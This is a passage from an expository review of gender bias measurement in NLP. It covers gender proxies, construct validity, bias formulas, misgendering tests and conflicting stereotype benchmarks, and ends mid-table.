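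That result is hard to interpret, because Spanish speakers also use the masculine for a person whose gender they don't know. Some of the 85% probably reflects this convention rather than a stereotype about housekeepers. But the convention can't explain everything, since several systems mostly used the feminine for nurses. The method can also count a noun's grammatical gender as a person's gender. One system often mistranslated *ertzain* (a Basque police officer) as *la Ertzaintza*, the police force. That noun is feminine, so the system appeared to favour women as police officers.

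The same confusion affects tests that use embeddings. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, point out that the embedding for *luna* ("moon") can end up near feminine words both because it appears with feminine articles and adjectives and because writers associate the moon with softness and emotion. Only the second reason involves stereotypes. Xiao and Li criticise a Spanish study and a benchmark for 30 European languages for failing to separate the two. They put thousands of Spanish and French nouns for inanimate things into bland template sentences, find the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to grammatical gender, and remove it.

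### Pronouns

Devinney and colleagues found that pronouns were the most common proxy for gender in their survey. They consider pronouns one of the better proxies in English, particularly in studies that go beyond "he" and "she".

A pronoun can be evidence of different things, depending on who chose it. When a woman writes her own biography in the third person, "she" shows how she wants others to refer to her, which is fairly good evidence of her gender identity. In a news report, "she" shows the reporter's judgement, so it is evidence of attributed gender. Neither use is direct evidence of the person's sex or legal record. Even pronouns that people choose for themselves do not each match a single gender, since a nonbinary person may use "she". Tests for misgendering therefore have to start from the pronouns a person has stated.

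Software used to find people in text can miss some of the pronouns they use. Cao and Daumé collected 95 documents, including Wikipedia articles about nonbinary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. "They" made up 35% of the pronouns, and neopronouns (newer third-person pronouns such as "xe" and "ze") made up 18%. Cao and Daumé then ran five coreference systems, programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. Every system detected at least 95% of the forms of "he" and "she". On average, the systems detected about 90% of the forms of "they" and 13% of the neopronouns, and two of them missed every neopronoun. These programs date from 2017 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. But any older dataset that relied on such software to find people will be missing many who use neopronouns.

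Singular "they" is harder to study than "he" or "she" because "they" is usually plural. Devinney and colleagues describe two studies that tried to include singular "they" but could not analyse its results in the same way as those for "he" and "she", partly because the models tended to process it as a plural.

### First names

A first name is the best evidence of attributed gender, since readers routinely infer a gender from it. It also correlates with sex and legal records, because parents usually choose a name soon after a doctor declares the baby a girl or a boy. It is weaker evidence of gender identity than a pronoun is, although a person who changes their name may be telling others something about their identity.

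Ackerman's example of an ambiguous name is "Taylor", shared by Taylor Swift, a woman, Taylor Lautner, a man, and Taylor Mason, a nonbinary television character who uses "they". Researchers often drop such names. *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* (Larson, 2017) describes a well-regarded study of Twitter users by David Bamman and colleagues, who compared the users' names with US census data. For 95% of the users, at least 85% of people with the same name belonged to one gender. That is a fairly strict standard, but assigning the majority gender to everyone with a name at the 85% threshold would still be wrong for about one person in seven.

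Dropping ambiguous names also changes who is in the study. Not every culture has strongly gendered names, so the people who remain tend to come from the cultural majority for which good data exist. The gender associated with a name can also vary by place. For example, "Jean" is usually a man's name in French and a woman's name in English. Cao and Daumé add that a database that permanently links a name to one gender cannot represent a person whose gender changes. Researchers assumed two genders in every study Devinney and colleagues surveyed that assigned gender from names, so they mislabeled every nonbinary person.

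Names can introduce differences unrelated to gender. When Gnadt and colleagues asked models to write about people with common German names, "Greta" and "Muhamed" led some models to write about famous people instead.

In research on groups, names make intersectional comparisons easier than most other proxies do. A researcher can compare results for names common among Black women of a certain generation in the United States with results for names common among white women of the same generation. The comparison needs many names, because any single name also has associations with age, class and religion.

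### Word pairs

Some researchers collect pairs of words that are supposed to differ only in gender, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". They subtract one word's embedding from the other's to get a direction, then measure how far along that direction words like "nurse" and "engineer" lie.

Word pairs are evidence of lexical gender, not of anyone's sex, identity or legal status. They can support a study informed by performativity because they show how writers use gendered words. But using them assumes that there are two opposite genders, so they can represent a nonbinary person only as somewhere between the two.

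Even obvious pairs of gendered words are rarely equivalent. Devinney and colleagues mention "bachelor" and "spinster". Unlike "bachelor", "spinster" is an insult, and "bachelor" also appears in the names of university degrees. The difference between the two words' embeddings therefore partly reflects contempt and higher education as well as gender.

### Word lists and the cancer analogy

A word list does not require every word to have a partner, but someone still has to decide which words belong on it. The history of that decision starts with Bolukbasi's analogies, which come from simple arithmetic on embeddings:

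$$\text{prostate cancer}-\text{he}+\text{she}\approx\text{ovarian cancer}$$

As the previous section described, Bolukbasi's team judged this result appropriate and kept it. Devinney and colleagues object that it treats ovaries and prostates, which are different organs with different diseases, as two versions of one thing, the way a king and a queen are two versions of a monarch.

The team's choice is partly defensible. Most text about patients with ovarian cancer uses "she", so removing that association would make the embeddings represent the text less accurately. But the team could have preserved the medical knowledge by using "female" and "male" instead of pronouns as the two ends of the comparison.

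*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) distinguished words with a gender by definition from words with a gender only by stereotype. "Doctor" and "nurse" have no gender by definition, though each word's embedding leans toward one gender. A researcher who wants to remove stereotypes without making "mother" neutral needs something like this distinction. However, Devinney and colleagues found "uterus", "penis", "testosterone" and "ovarian cancer" on the lists of words that were supposed to have a gender by definition.

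Other researchers then reused the lists. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) adopted 223 feminine and 223 masculine words, together with 166 stereotyped professions from Bolukbasi's team. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) includes a list of "dictionary defined gendered words" and uses it to separate "correctly gendered" words from those that should be neutral. Along with "sister" and "uncle", the list contains "prostate", "womb", "viagra" and "obstetrics". Obstetrics has practitioners of every gender, so the word must be listed because of the patients' bodies.

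Researchers who use such a list to protect words from debiasing preserve the link between bodies and gender, and those who use it to measure gender count words about the body as gendered. In the invented sentence "He asked the surgeon about his uterus", a program that counts words from the list would find two masculine words and one feminine word, although the sentence is about one man.

Devinney and colleagues found the same assumption in how researchers discuss their results. Some papers dismiss "he gave birth" as "meaningless" or "nonsensical", but the sentence is only unlikely, because some trans men give birth.

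Word lists that include both "waitress" and "womb" fit neither a definition of gender as sex nor one of gender as social roles, but they would be easy to repair. A researcher who defines gender as sex could keep the bodily words and drop "waitress" and "queen", which have nothing to do with anatomy, and one who studies social roles could do the reverse.

### Annotators' labels

Many studies pay annotators to label the gender of an author or of a person in a text. These labels are attributions, so they fit attributed gender almost perfectly, but they can't establish identity, sex or legal status. An annotator may be right about all three, but the researcher can't know without asking the person or checking a document.

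Annotators' labels also depend more on other proxies than they appear to. Cao and Daumé gave people Wikipedia passages that contained a pronoun and two names, and asked which name the pronoun referred to. They then hid different clues by replacing "he" and "she" with neutral pronouns, reducing first names to initials, changing words such as "sister" to "sibling", and deleting titles such as "Mrs".

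Accuracy fell sharply when gendered pronouns were hidden, and names were another significant clue. Hiding gendered nouns or titles made no significant difference, possibly because they were rarer. Only 49% of the passages contained a gendered noun and 3% a title, while all of them contained names and pronouns. The task was to match a pronoun with a name, so the results do not directly show how people would label an author's gender. They do suggest that readers rely on much the same clues as software, so a researcher who uses annotators to check labels based on names may be checking them against judgments based on the same names.

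Larson gives a 2010 study as an example of circular reasoning. The researchers wanted to predict gender from tweets, and they found about 500 users of each gender by starting from sororities, fraternities and hygiene products for women and men. They used what people said and followed on Twitter to decide their gender, then used what people said on Twitter to predict it. Bamman and colleagues call this kind of analysis "a house of mirrors". If researchers assume two genders with different habits and select people who have those habits, they can't discover that the assumption was wrong.

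### Profile photos

A photo is evidence of how someone looks, and a gender label based on it is another attribution. The photo could also help in a study of social position in Haslanger's sense, but it doesn't show how others treat the person.

Some researchers ask annotators to judge gender from the photos, and others use software that classifies faces. Devinney and colleagues cite evidence that commercial gender classifiers make more mistakes with people of colour, particularly dark-skinned women. A study that used such software to look for bias against women would therefore misclassify dark-skinned women more often than other women. The software also typically has only two gender labels, and many people use a photo that doesn't show their own face.

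### Asking people

Larson argues that participants' own statements should be the "gold standard" for assigning gender. A person normally knows their own gender identity better than anyone else, and asking them respects their right to describe themselves.

Self-report still has limits, as Larson acknowledges. People may understand the question differently. A woman of 76 who has always lived in the United States and a woman of 20 who recently moved from Turkey to Germany may both answer "female" but have very different ideas of what that involves. If a website offers only "male" and "female", a nonbinary user has to give a wrong answer or none. Adding "other" can be insulting, and a very long list of options may alert people that the study is about gender. Researchers who take the answers from social media profiles also need to consider users who skipped the question or lied.

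An open text box avoids some of these problems, but the researcher still has to sort the answers. In a 2016 study, Larson let people write whatever they liked and received eight different labels, including "Fem", "F", "Cis Male" and "Masculine". Larson sorted these into two groups, called "Gender F" and "Gender M" to remind readers that the researcher had created them. Larson concedes that the result was still a gender binary. But readers can see how it was made and criticise it, which they couldn't do if the study had only mentioned "male" and "female" participants.

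One alternative is a personality questionnaire such as the Bem Sex Role Inventory, from 1974, which associates independence and athleticism with masculinity, and loyalty and sympathy with femininity. It measures something closer to behaviour than identity. But its stereotypes date from 1974, and women's average masculinity score rose steadily over the following years. A change in the score may mean that women changed, or that the traits stopped being masculine.

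Self-report is the best method only for some questions, and Larson gives an example where it would be the wrong choice. A researcher studying whether a teacher treats girls and boys differently needs to know which pupils the teacher takes to be girls. The pupils' own answers would help answer a different question, such as whether the teacher gets anyone's gender wrong.

Larson draws four guidelines from all this:

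1. State the theory of gender behind the research question.
2. Avoid using gender as a variable unless the question requires it.
3. Explain how the study assigned people or texts to categories.
4. Respect the difficulties people may have in stating their gender.

These requirements are less demanding than they sound. For the theory, Larson would accept a definition quoted from earlier research, with some sign that the researcher has read it. Explaining the categories can take more work. Readers need the code if a program labelled the data, or, if people did, the instructions they followed and a measure of how often they agreed.

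A reviewer of Larson's paper worried that its advice to avoid gender would discourage people from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that gender is necessary for such checks, so the advice does not rule them out.

### Authors, people in the text, and groups

Larson's guidelines are mainly about people who write texts or take part in studies, but many bias tests are about people mentioned in texts. A proxy for gender that works for one group may fail for the other. When a woman writes about her father, the pronoun "he" is evidence of his gender, while the name in the byline is evidence of hers. Researchers can often ask an author for their gender, at least in principle, but they can rarely ask a person in a news story and can never ask a fictional character. Professional biographies like those in *Bias in Bios* are unusual because the author and the subject are probably the same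 person.

It also matters whether the study makes a claim about an individual or a group. Devinney and colleagues discuss a technique that swaps the gendered words in a text, so that "she" becomes "he", to see whether a model's output changes. Some researchers exempt proper names because calling Queen Elizabeth a king would be incorrect. That is true of Elizabeth II, and using "he" for her would be misgendering, but it isn't true of everyone called Elizabeth, since one of the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films has a King Elizabeth.

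In a study of individuals, each wrong gender label is a wrong statement about someone. A researcher comparing groups can tolerate some wrong labels as long as they don't distort the comparison, and can calculate whether they do.

### What wrong labels do to a result

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose that a system approves loans for 70% of women and 80% of men, and that a study covers 1,000 of each. The researchers assign gender by first name, which gives the wrong answer for 10% of the women and 10% of the men. The group labelled "women" then contains 900 women and 100 men, and the group labelled "men" contains 900 men and 100 women. The approval rates in the two groups are

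$$0.9\times 70\%+0.1\times 80\%=71\%$$

$$0.9\times 80\%+0.1\times 70\%=79\%$$

so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. For two groups of equal size with the same error rate $e$ in both directions,

$$\text{measured gap}=(1-2e)\times\text{true gap}$$

If half the labels are wrong, the measured gap disappears. A researcher who knows the error rate can correct the measured gap by dividing, in this case 8 by 0.8. The correction assumes that mislabelled women fare no better or worse than other women, and likewise for men. If women with ambiguous names do unusually well, for example, the corrected gap will be wrong.

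The calculation also assumes that the system treats people according to their actual gender. A system given only an application form is more likely to respond to the name. Suppose it approves 70% of applicants with women's names and 80% of those with men's names. A study that uses names then finds the full 10-point gap, while a study that uses the same applicants' self-reported gender finds 8 points. Both figures are correct. The gap is 10 points by attributed gender and 8 points by gender identity, so readers need to know which definition the researchers intended in order to interpret either number.

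Leaving out a category can hide a harm completely. Suppose that the labels are now correct for women and men, but that 2% of the people in each group are nonbinary, and that the system approves them 30 points less often than the rest of their group. The averages become

$$0.98\times 70\%+0.02\times 40\%=69.4\%$$

$$0.98\times 80\%+0.02\times 50\%=79.4\%$$

Each average falls by 0.6 points, so the gap between them is still exactly 10. A researcher who looks only at the gap will not detect the worst treatment in the data, however large the sample.

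If the same study let applicants report their own gender and included a third category, it would record 40 of its 2,000 applicants as nonbinary. Their approval rate would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. That is small enough to detect a shortfall of 30 points, but a shortfall of 10 could easily be mistaken for chance.

### Which proxy fits which definition

In the table, "strong" means the proxy is direct evidence of gender under that definition. "Weak" means the proxy is often right, but only because the definitions classify most people the same way. "Partial" means the proxy captures one part of what the definition requires.

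| Proxy | Sex | Social position | Gender identity | Performativity | Attributed gender | Legal record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Weak | Weak | Fairly strong if the person chose them | Partial: one act among many | Strong if someone else chose them | Weak |
| First names | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial: one act among many | Strong for groups, weaker for individuals | Weak |
| Word pairs | None | None | None | Partial: how writers use two categories | Partial: clues for readers | None |
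| Word lists | Partial, for bodily words only | None | None | Partial: how writers use gendered words | Partial: clues for readers | None |
| Annotators' labels | Weak | Partial: perception without treatment | Weak | Partial: how others read the acts | Strong | Weak |
| Profile photos | Weak | Partial: appearance without treatment | Weak | Partial: appearance only | Strong, once someone has judged them | Weak |
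| Self-report | Strong only if the question is about sex | Weak | Strong | Partial: one act among many | Weak | Strong only if the question is about documents |

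## When a bias test measures what it claims to measure

A proxy that fits the study's definition of gender puts people or texts into the right groups. The researcher still has to turn those groups into a score, which can be misleading even if every label is correct. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem since at least the 1950s, because they also measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence.

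### Constructs and operationalizations

*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) applies vocabulary from psychology to language models. A construct is something a researcher wants to know about but can't observe directly, and an operationalization is a procedure that produces a number for it. Intelligence is a construct, and an IQ test is one operationalization of it. Likewise, gender bias in a model is a construct, and WEAT and Kurita's fill-in score are two operationalizations of it.

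Psychologists have made progress in studying intelligence without agreeing on a definition, and van der Wal and colleagues expect the same to be possible for bias, provided each study states its own assumptions. Otherwise, two teams may compare scores without noticing that they were trying to measure different things.

A test's scores may not be proportional to the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose a teacher tests arithmetic by asking children to calculate 8!, 9! and 10! (8! means 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1). A child who gets two right probably isn't twice as good at arithmetic as a child who gets one right. The test also can't separate average children from weak ones, since both will get none right. Similarly, a model with double the bias score of another may be only slightly more biased, and a test that distinguishes well between extremely biased models may be useless for moderately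 biased ones.

### Reliability

A reliable test gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Two people who label the same model answers should mostly agree (inter-rater reliability). The items in a test should roughly agree with one another (internal consistency), and a reworded prompt should give about the same score as the original (parallel-form reliability). Repeating the test should give a similar score (test–retest reliability).

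For a language model, repeating the test can mean retraining the model from a different random starting point. In research that van der Wal and colleagues review, gender bias scores for older word embeddings barely changed after retraining, but scores for BERT changed a lot. Either the test was noisy or the retrained models had learned different amounts of bias, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

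A reliable test does not necessarily measure what it is meant to measure. A test that repeats the same question fifty times has perfect internal consistency. A program that treats every mention of a uterus as a reference to a woman is also consistent, but it will consistently misclassify men who have a uterus.

### Kinds of construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. Strictly, it is a property of a particular use of the test, so a score that is good evidence of bias in a model may be poor evidence of bias in the society that produced the training text.

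Jacobs and Wallach's 2021 work on measurement and fairness brought several kinds of validity from the social sciences into research on algorithms, and van der Wal and colleagues build on it. **Content validity** means that a test covers every important part of the construct and nothing else. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that gender bias may include both treating men as the default and stereotypes about each gender. A test that counts how often a model calls an unspecified person "he" covers only the first. If a study's definition of gender includes nonbinary people, a test limited to women and men is also incomplete.

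**Convergent validity** means that a test agrees with other tests of the same construct. WEAT and Kurita's score failed this check on BERT, where only one found a clear association between gender and careers. Such disagreement is hard to interpret because no bias test is good enough to be the standard for the others. WEAT's creators compared its results with those of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words and categories, but psychologists dispute that test's validity too.

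**Discriminant validity**, which van der Wal and colleagues call divergent validity, means that a test does not track things it shouldn't. For example, a test of stereotypes in German shouldn't mainly reflect which nouns are feminine. But a strong correlation with grammatical gender is a fault only if the researcher considers grammatical gender separate from gender bias. A researcher who considers it a component of gender bias would take the same correlation as evidence that the test works. A model's general ability can also affect its score, since a small model that doesn't understand the questions may answer at random and so appear unbiased.

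**Predictive validity** means that the score predicts a related outcome, such as whether recruiters who use the model interview fewer women. Van der Wal and colleagues see this as largely the same as convergent validity, except that the comparison is made later. They also leave out **consequential validity**, which concerns the effects of using a test, because a test can be accurate and still do harm. For instance, a company might advertise a good score on a two-gender test as proof that its model treats everyone fairly. The contents of van der Wal's 2026 thesis, *Taking a Step Back*, show the same selection of convergent, divergent and content validity.

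### A construct inside a construct

Gender is also a construct, so a gender bias score has one construct inside another. To calculate a score, a researcher needs five things:

- a set of gender categories, $G$;
- a rule, $a$, that assigns each person or text $i$ to a category;
- an outcome, $y_i$, such as whether the system approved a loan;
- a comparison formula, $D$;
- a norm, $n$, meaning the pattern of outcomes that would count as unbiased.

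The researcher averages the outcome within each category and then measures how far the averages depart from the norm:

$$\bar y_g=\operatorname{mean}\{y_i : a(i)=g\},\qquad \text{bias}=D\big((\bar y_g)_{g\in G},\,n\big)$$

For the surgeons in *Bias in Bios*, $G$ contains women and men, and $a$ assigns each person to a group by the pronoun in their biography. The outcome is 1 if the classifier labels the person a surgeon and 0 if it doesn't. $D$ is the women's average outcome minus the men's, and $n$ is a difference of zero.

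The study's definition of gender should determine $G$, and whether $a$ is a good rule also depends on that definition. The score is evidence about bias only if the choices of $G$ and $a$ are both sound.

### Formulas that allow only two genders

The formula used to compare groups can itself imply a definition of gender. Suppose a system approves loans for 70% of women, 80% of men and 45% of nonbinary applicants (invented figures). The most common formula, a signed difference, subtracts one group's rate from another's, so subtracting the men's rate from the women's gives −10 points. This formula compares only two groups, so even a researcher who has recorded a third must leave it out. A line in embedding space from "he" to "she" has the same limitation.

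A largest gap, the highest rate minus the lowest, works for any number of groups. Here it is 35 points. Another option is a divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, propose a general measure of this kind called DivDist. It starts with the strength of the association between each group and some concept, such as "scientist". Dividing each strength by the total gives shares $p_g$ that add up to 1, and the score is their distance from a set of reference shares $p_{0,g}$:

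$$\text{bias}=\sum_{g\in G}\left|p_g-p_{0,g}\right|$$

The same arithmetic works on approval rates. The three rates add up to 195, so the shares are 0.359, 0.410 and 0.231. If the reference is an equal share of one third each, the bias is

$$0.026+0.077+0.103\approx 0.21$$

With only women and men, it would be 0.07. For two groups and an equal reference, the formula reduces to $(a_1-a_2)/(a_1+a_2)$, where $a_1$ is the larger strength. Bommasani and Liang use this to show that several older measures are special cases of theirs, apart from scaling.

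| Formula | Genders allowed | Result in the example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | Two | −10 points | Misses the worst-treated group |
| Largest gap | Any number | 35 points | Tends to grow by chance when a group is small |
| Divergence from equal shares | Any number | 0.21 | Doesn't show which group is worse off |

Divergence scores are also hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of genders. The maximum distance from equal shares is 1 for two genders but about 1.33 for three.

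In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) draws on queer studies, a humanities field that examines gender and sexuality, to argue that binary thinking affects how researchers measure bias as well as which genders they include. Adding groups therefore does not answer this objection. Calado identifies two "myths".

The first myth is that bias is categorical, either present or absent. Calado objects that measures such as WEAT combine stereotypes, underrepresentation and denigration in a single score. In one of Calado's examples, names that were rare in the training text had less positive associations in the embeddings, and these names typically belonged to minority groups. A researcher can't tell from a negativity score whether the text insulted these groups or just seldom mentioned them, although the two problems need different solutions.

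Making the genders symmetrical can leave bias in place, contrary to the second myth, that bias is zero-sum and symmetry removes it. Bolukbasi's team tried to create something like this symmetry when they adjusted embeddings so that "babysit" was equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather". Gonen and Goldberg later found that after such adjustments, the stereotype remained in the relationships between supposedly neutral words, with "nurse" still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

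"Categorical" seems a slightly unfair description of WEAT, which gives a graded score. But the complaint about merging different harms also applies to graded scores, including divergences over many genders. It is an objection to content validity, because the construct has several parts and the score doesn't separate them. Calado focuses on word embeddings and leaves nonbinary identities to future work, so the paper doesn't offer a replacement formula. It does suggest using the binary's own stereotypes to undermine it, for example by adding phrases that mix them, such as "the pretty doctor", to training text.

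### What would count as unbiased

Bommasani and Liang argue that bias is always relative to a reference. They mention three kinds: an ideal, society as it currently is, and a technical baseline such as the training data. A translation system that exactly reproduces the patterns in its training text is unbiased compared with that text, but may be badly biased compared with an ideal of equality.

In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 short descriptions of people in photographs, made versions with the gender swapped or removed, and asked six models which of 26 emotions each person was feeling. They used a 50:50 norm, which counts a model as unbiased if it predicts each emotion equally often for men and women. They say they chose this norm because nobody knows the true distribution of emotions by gender and because an equal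 split provides a clear baseline for comparing models. They stress that it isn't a claim about what men and women actually feel.

Their main statistical test compares only men with women, even though they also ran the descriptions without gender. It found a significant difference in 4 of 155 combinations of model and emotion. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about eight, so this test gives little evidence of bias by their norm.

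In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) instead compared a model's output with US labour statistics. They asked four versions of OLMo 3, an open model, to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the workers' gender. A second model labelled each main character as male, female or neither. The first version had only learned to predict text, and the other three came from successive stages of the training that turns such a model into an assistant. In those three, the odds of a female character were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times as high as in the first. Except in heavily male-dominated occupations, the models wrote about women more often than expected from the labour statistics.

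The choice of norm can reverse the conclusion. If 20% of workers in an occupation are women, and the original model makes 20% of its characters in that occupation women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises the model's share to about 44%. Training has then increased the bias from zero to 24 points if the norm is labour statistics, but reduced it from 30 points to 6 if the norm is 50:50.

The better norm depends on the purpose of the study. Labour statistics suit a study of whether a model describes the workforce accurately, but using them treats existing inequality as neutral. An equal split suits a study of whether a model reinforces stereotypes, although an accurate description of a male-dominated trade would then count as biased. Labour statistics are also only a rough guide to stereotypes, as van der Wal and colleagues note, because a job can have a strong gender association even if its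 workforce is fairly balanced.

The norm can determine the gender categories too. Gadhia and colleagues treat gender as binary because the labour statistics have only two categories, though they acknowledge that gender identity isn't binary. In the formula above, this means $n$ determines $G$, but the definition of gender should. Switching to equal shares doesn't necessarily help. If a model's characters were 49% men, 49% women and 2% nonbinary people, their divergence from equal thirds would be 0.63, yet few people would want a third of all characters to be nonbinary. Equality makes more sense as a norm for rates, such as loan approval rates, than for how often a model mentions each group.

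### Two ways to test for misgendering

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) found in *Agree to Disagree?* that two standard methods of testing for misgendering often give different results for the same model and sentence. This happens even though misgendering tests seem to avoid the problem of choosing a norm, since the right answer is whatever pronoun the person uses.

One method compares probabilities. The researcher fills a blank with "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in turn, and the model passes if the person's own pronoun makes the text most likely. In the other method, the model continues a text about the person, and a program checks the first pronoun in the continuation.

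Subramonian and colleagues took three existing datasets and converted each so that they could use both methods on it:

- MISGENDERED states a named person's pronouns and then leaves a blank for one of them.
- RUFF describes someone by occupation, such as an accountant, and shows the pronoun in use before leaving a blank.
- TANGO gives an opening sentence that contains the person's pronoun, and the model writes what comes next.

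Researchers compared generation tests with probability tests by converting each kind into the other. To turn a fill-in-the-blank item into a generation test, they cut the text off just before the blank and let the model continue. They also tried filling in the correct pronoun and letting the model continue from the end of the sentence. To turn TANGO into a probability test, they blanked out a pronoun in the model's own continuation. They tested six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, and the two methods conflicted on 20.2% of instances overall and 24.2% of those with "xe".

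The methods' results can be almost uncorrelated even when the conflict rate is only about 20%. On MISGENDERED, the correlation was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun, ranging from −0.05 to 0.18.

High agreement and no correlation can occur together when both tests nearly always give the same verdict. In this invented example, the two tests each judge 1,000 sentences:

| | Generation test: correct | Generation test: misgendering |
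|---|---|---|
| **Probability test: correct** | 855 | 95 |
| **Probability test: misgendering** | 45 | 5 |

The tests agree on 860 sentences, or 86%, but the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other. The generation test finds misgendering in 10% of the sentences that the probability test flagged (5 of 50) and in 10% of the sentences that it didn't flag (95 of 950).

Subramonian and colleagues measure this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for complete disagreement. If $a$ and $d$ are the numbers of sentences that both tests judge correct and both judge misgendering, and $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of conflict, then

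$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

In the example, $ad=855\times5=4{,}275$ and $bc=95\times45=4{,}275$, so the coefficient is 0. The tests agree 86% of the time only because both usually return "correct".

Poor reliability probably explains part of the near-zero correlations, so they don't necessarily mean that the methods measure different constructs. When Subramonian and colleagues had a model continue the same text five times, it sometimes used the right pronoun in one continuation and the wrong one in the next, especially for "xe". Their correlations use only one of the five continuations, and a test with that much random variation can't correlate strongly with anything.

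On TANGO the correlations were much higher, from 0.40 to 0.76, probably because the blanked sentences came from the model's own writing, so the two tests shared most of their text. Subramonian and colleagues suspect that the models would rarely write sentences like those in MISGENDERED and RUFF. If so, results from the probability method on those datasets are weak evidence of what a chatbot's users will see. They recommend choosing the method that matches how people will use the model.

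### Misgendering without a wrong pronoun

Two of the researchers then read 2,400 of the generated texts from MISGENDERED and RUFF. On 200 texts that both labelled, they agreed about the pronouns 96% of the time. The program that checked the first pronoun was often less accurate. It missed wrong pronouns later in the text and couldn't detect when a pronoun referred to somebody else.

The program also counted a text with no pronouns as correct. Many models avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or occupation. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did this particularly often for people who use "xe", although it handled the other pronouns well. Whether this counts as a success depends on what the test is meant to measure, because the model avoided misgendering these people but treated them differently from everyone else.

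Some models used gendered nouns that nothing in the text supported. Given text stating that Elizabeth's pronouns were "he/him/his", some still called Elizabeth a girl. Counting pronouns would not catch this. It may not always be misgendering, since some people who use "he" might not mind the word "girl", and Subramonian and colleagues say that it depends on the person. A study that defines gender as identity can't tell from the pronoun alone whether the noun misgenders someone, so its test items would also have to state the person's gender.

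In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) study misgendering in a more ordinary task, rewriting a text. They paid 100 people in Ireland, India and the United States to write 640 messages, emails and notes about someone identified by a name, an occupation, a title or a family relationship. The texts are short, averaging 66 words, but longer than single test sentences. Some use "he", "she" or "they" for the person, and others use no pronoun.

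In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite texts as both journalism and humour. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. They made far more errors when the original used "they" or no pronoun, and usually followed stereotypes by making nurses women and doctors men. When the noun had no strong stereotype, they tended to use "he".

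One text refers to a Mrs. Thompson as "they" throughout. When GPT-4o rewrote it, the model used "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" inside a quotation. The change to "she" is an error if the pronoun is the evidence of Mrs. Thompson's gender, as it is in ProText. A researcher who relied on the title "Mrs." would not count it as an error.

The models also assumed that couples were a man and a woman, even when the original text didn't rule out a same-sex couple. In a text about Eli Thompson cooking for "the husband", a model changed the phrase to "her husband". When a writer announced plans to marry Kelsey and call her "my wife", Gemini's version had Kelsey agreeing to "make an honest man out of me".

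ProText's scoring rule allows a model to replace "he" or "she" with "they", though Kotek and colleagues concede that some people would consider this misgendering. The models made this replacement only for people whose gender was unexpected for the job, such as a male florist, or whose job had no strong stereotype. This pattern looks like gender bias, but the score doesn't count it.

### Stereotype benchmarks that disagree

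StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes, both contain pairs of nearly identical sentences, one stereotypical and one not. Both count a model as biased if it assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence in over half of the pairs, so they should rank models in much the same order. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested this on the gender items with 19 versions of BERT and similar models, many of them altered to reduce bias.

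The rank correlation between CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet was only 0.325, where 1 would mean that they put the models in the same order. With so few models, chance could explain a correlation that small. An ALBERT model scored 50.3% on CrowS-Pairs, which is almost perfectly neutral, but 62.2% on StereoSet. Anyone who had used only CrowS-Pairs would have concluded that the model had no gender bias.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar first suspected badly written items. In one StereoSet pair, the two versions describe someone's mother as "nurturing" or "masculine", which changes the trait but not the gender. They edited or removed such items so that the two versions in each remaining pair differed only in gender, which left 410 of the 462 pairs. The correlation rose to 0.447.

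They then sorted the pairs by the kind of stereotype involved, using categories adapted from social psychology:

| Kind of stereotype | Share of StereoSet | Share of CrowS-Pairs | Correlation between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 22.9% | 7.0% | 0.787 |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 43.5% | 34.8% | 0.477 |
| Roles and behaviours | 22.0% | 53.5% | 0.303 |
| Physical characteristics | 11.7% | 4.7% | 0.511 |

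More than half of CrowS-Pairs concerns what women and men do, such as who washes the dishes, compared with less than a quarter of StereoSet. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar gave each kind of stereotype equal weight in both benchmarks, the correlation between them rose to 0.667. So a good part of the disagreement was a problem of content validity, because the benchmarks had sampled parts of the same construct in different proportions.

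A correlation of 0.667 still leaves plenty of disagreement. The correlation for roles and behaviours, the largest category in CrowS-Pairs, was so weak that it could be due to chance. One expert did all the sorting, and the categories overlap. For instance, a sentence saying that women are too emotional for science involves both a belief and a trait. Weighting the categories equally is only one option. A researcher who defines gender as a pattern of behaviour would have reason to weight roles more heavily, while one who defines it as social position might want items about status and power, which have no category of their own here.

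### Building a measure from a definition

Bommasani and Liang tried to avoid such problems by defining bias before designing their measures. They define social bias as the divergence between a concept's observed associations with a set of social groups and the associations specified by a chosen reference. Each part of the definition corresponds to a step in DivDist, their measurement framework. They used DivDist to build five measures: two for text, one for older word embeddings and two for models such as BERT. They then tested the measures against eight criteria based on Jacobs and Wallach's account.

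| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
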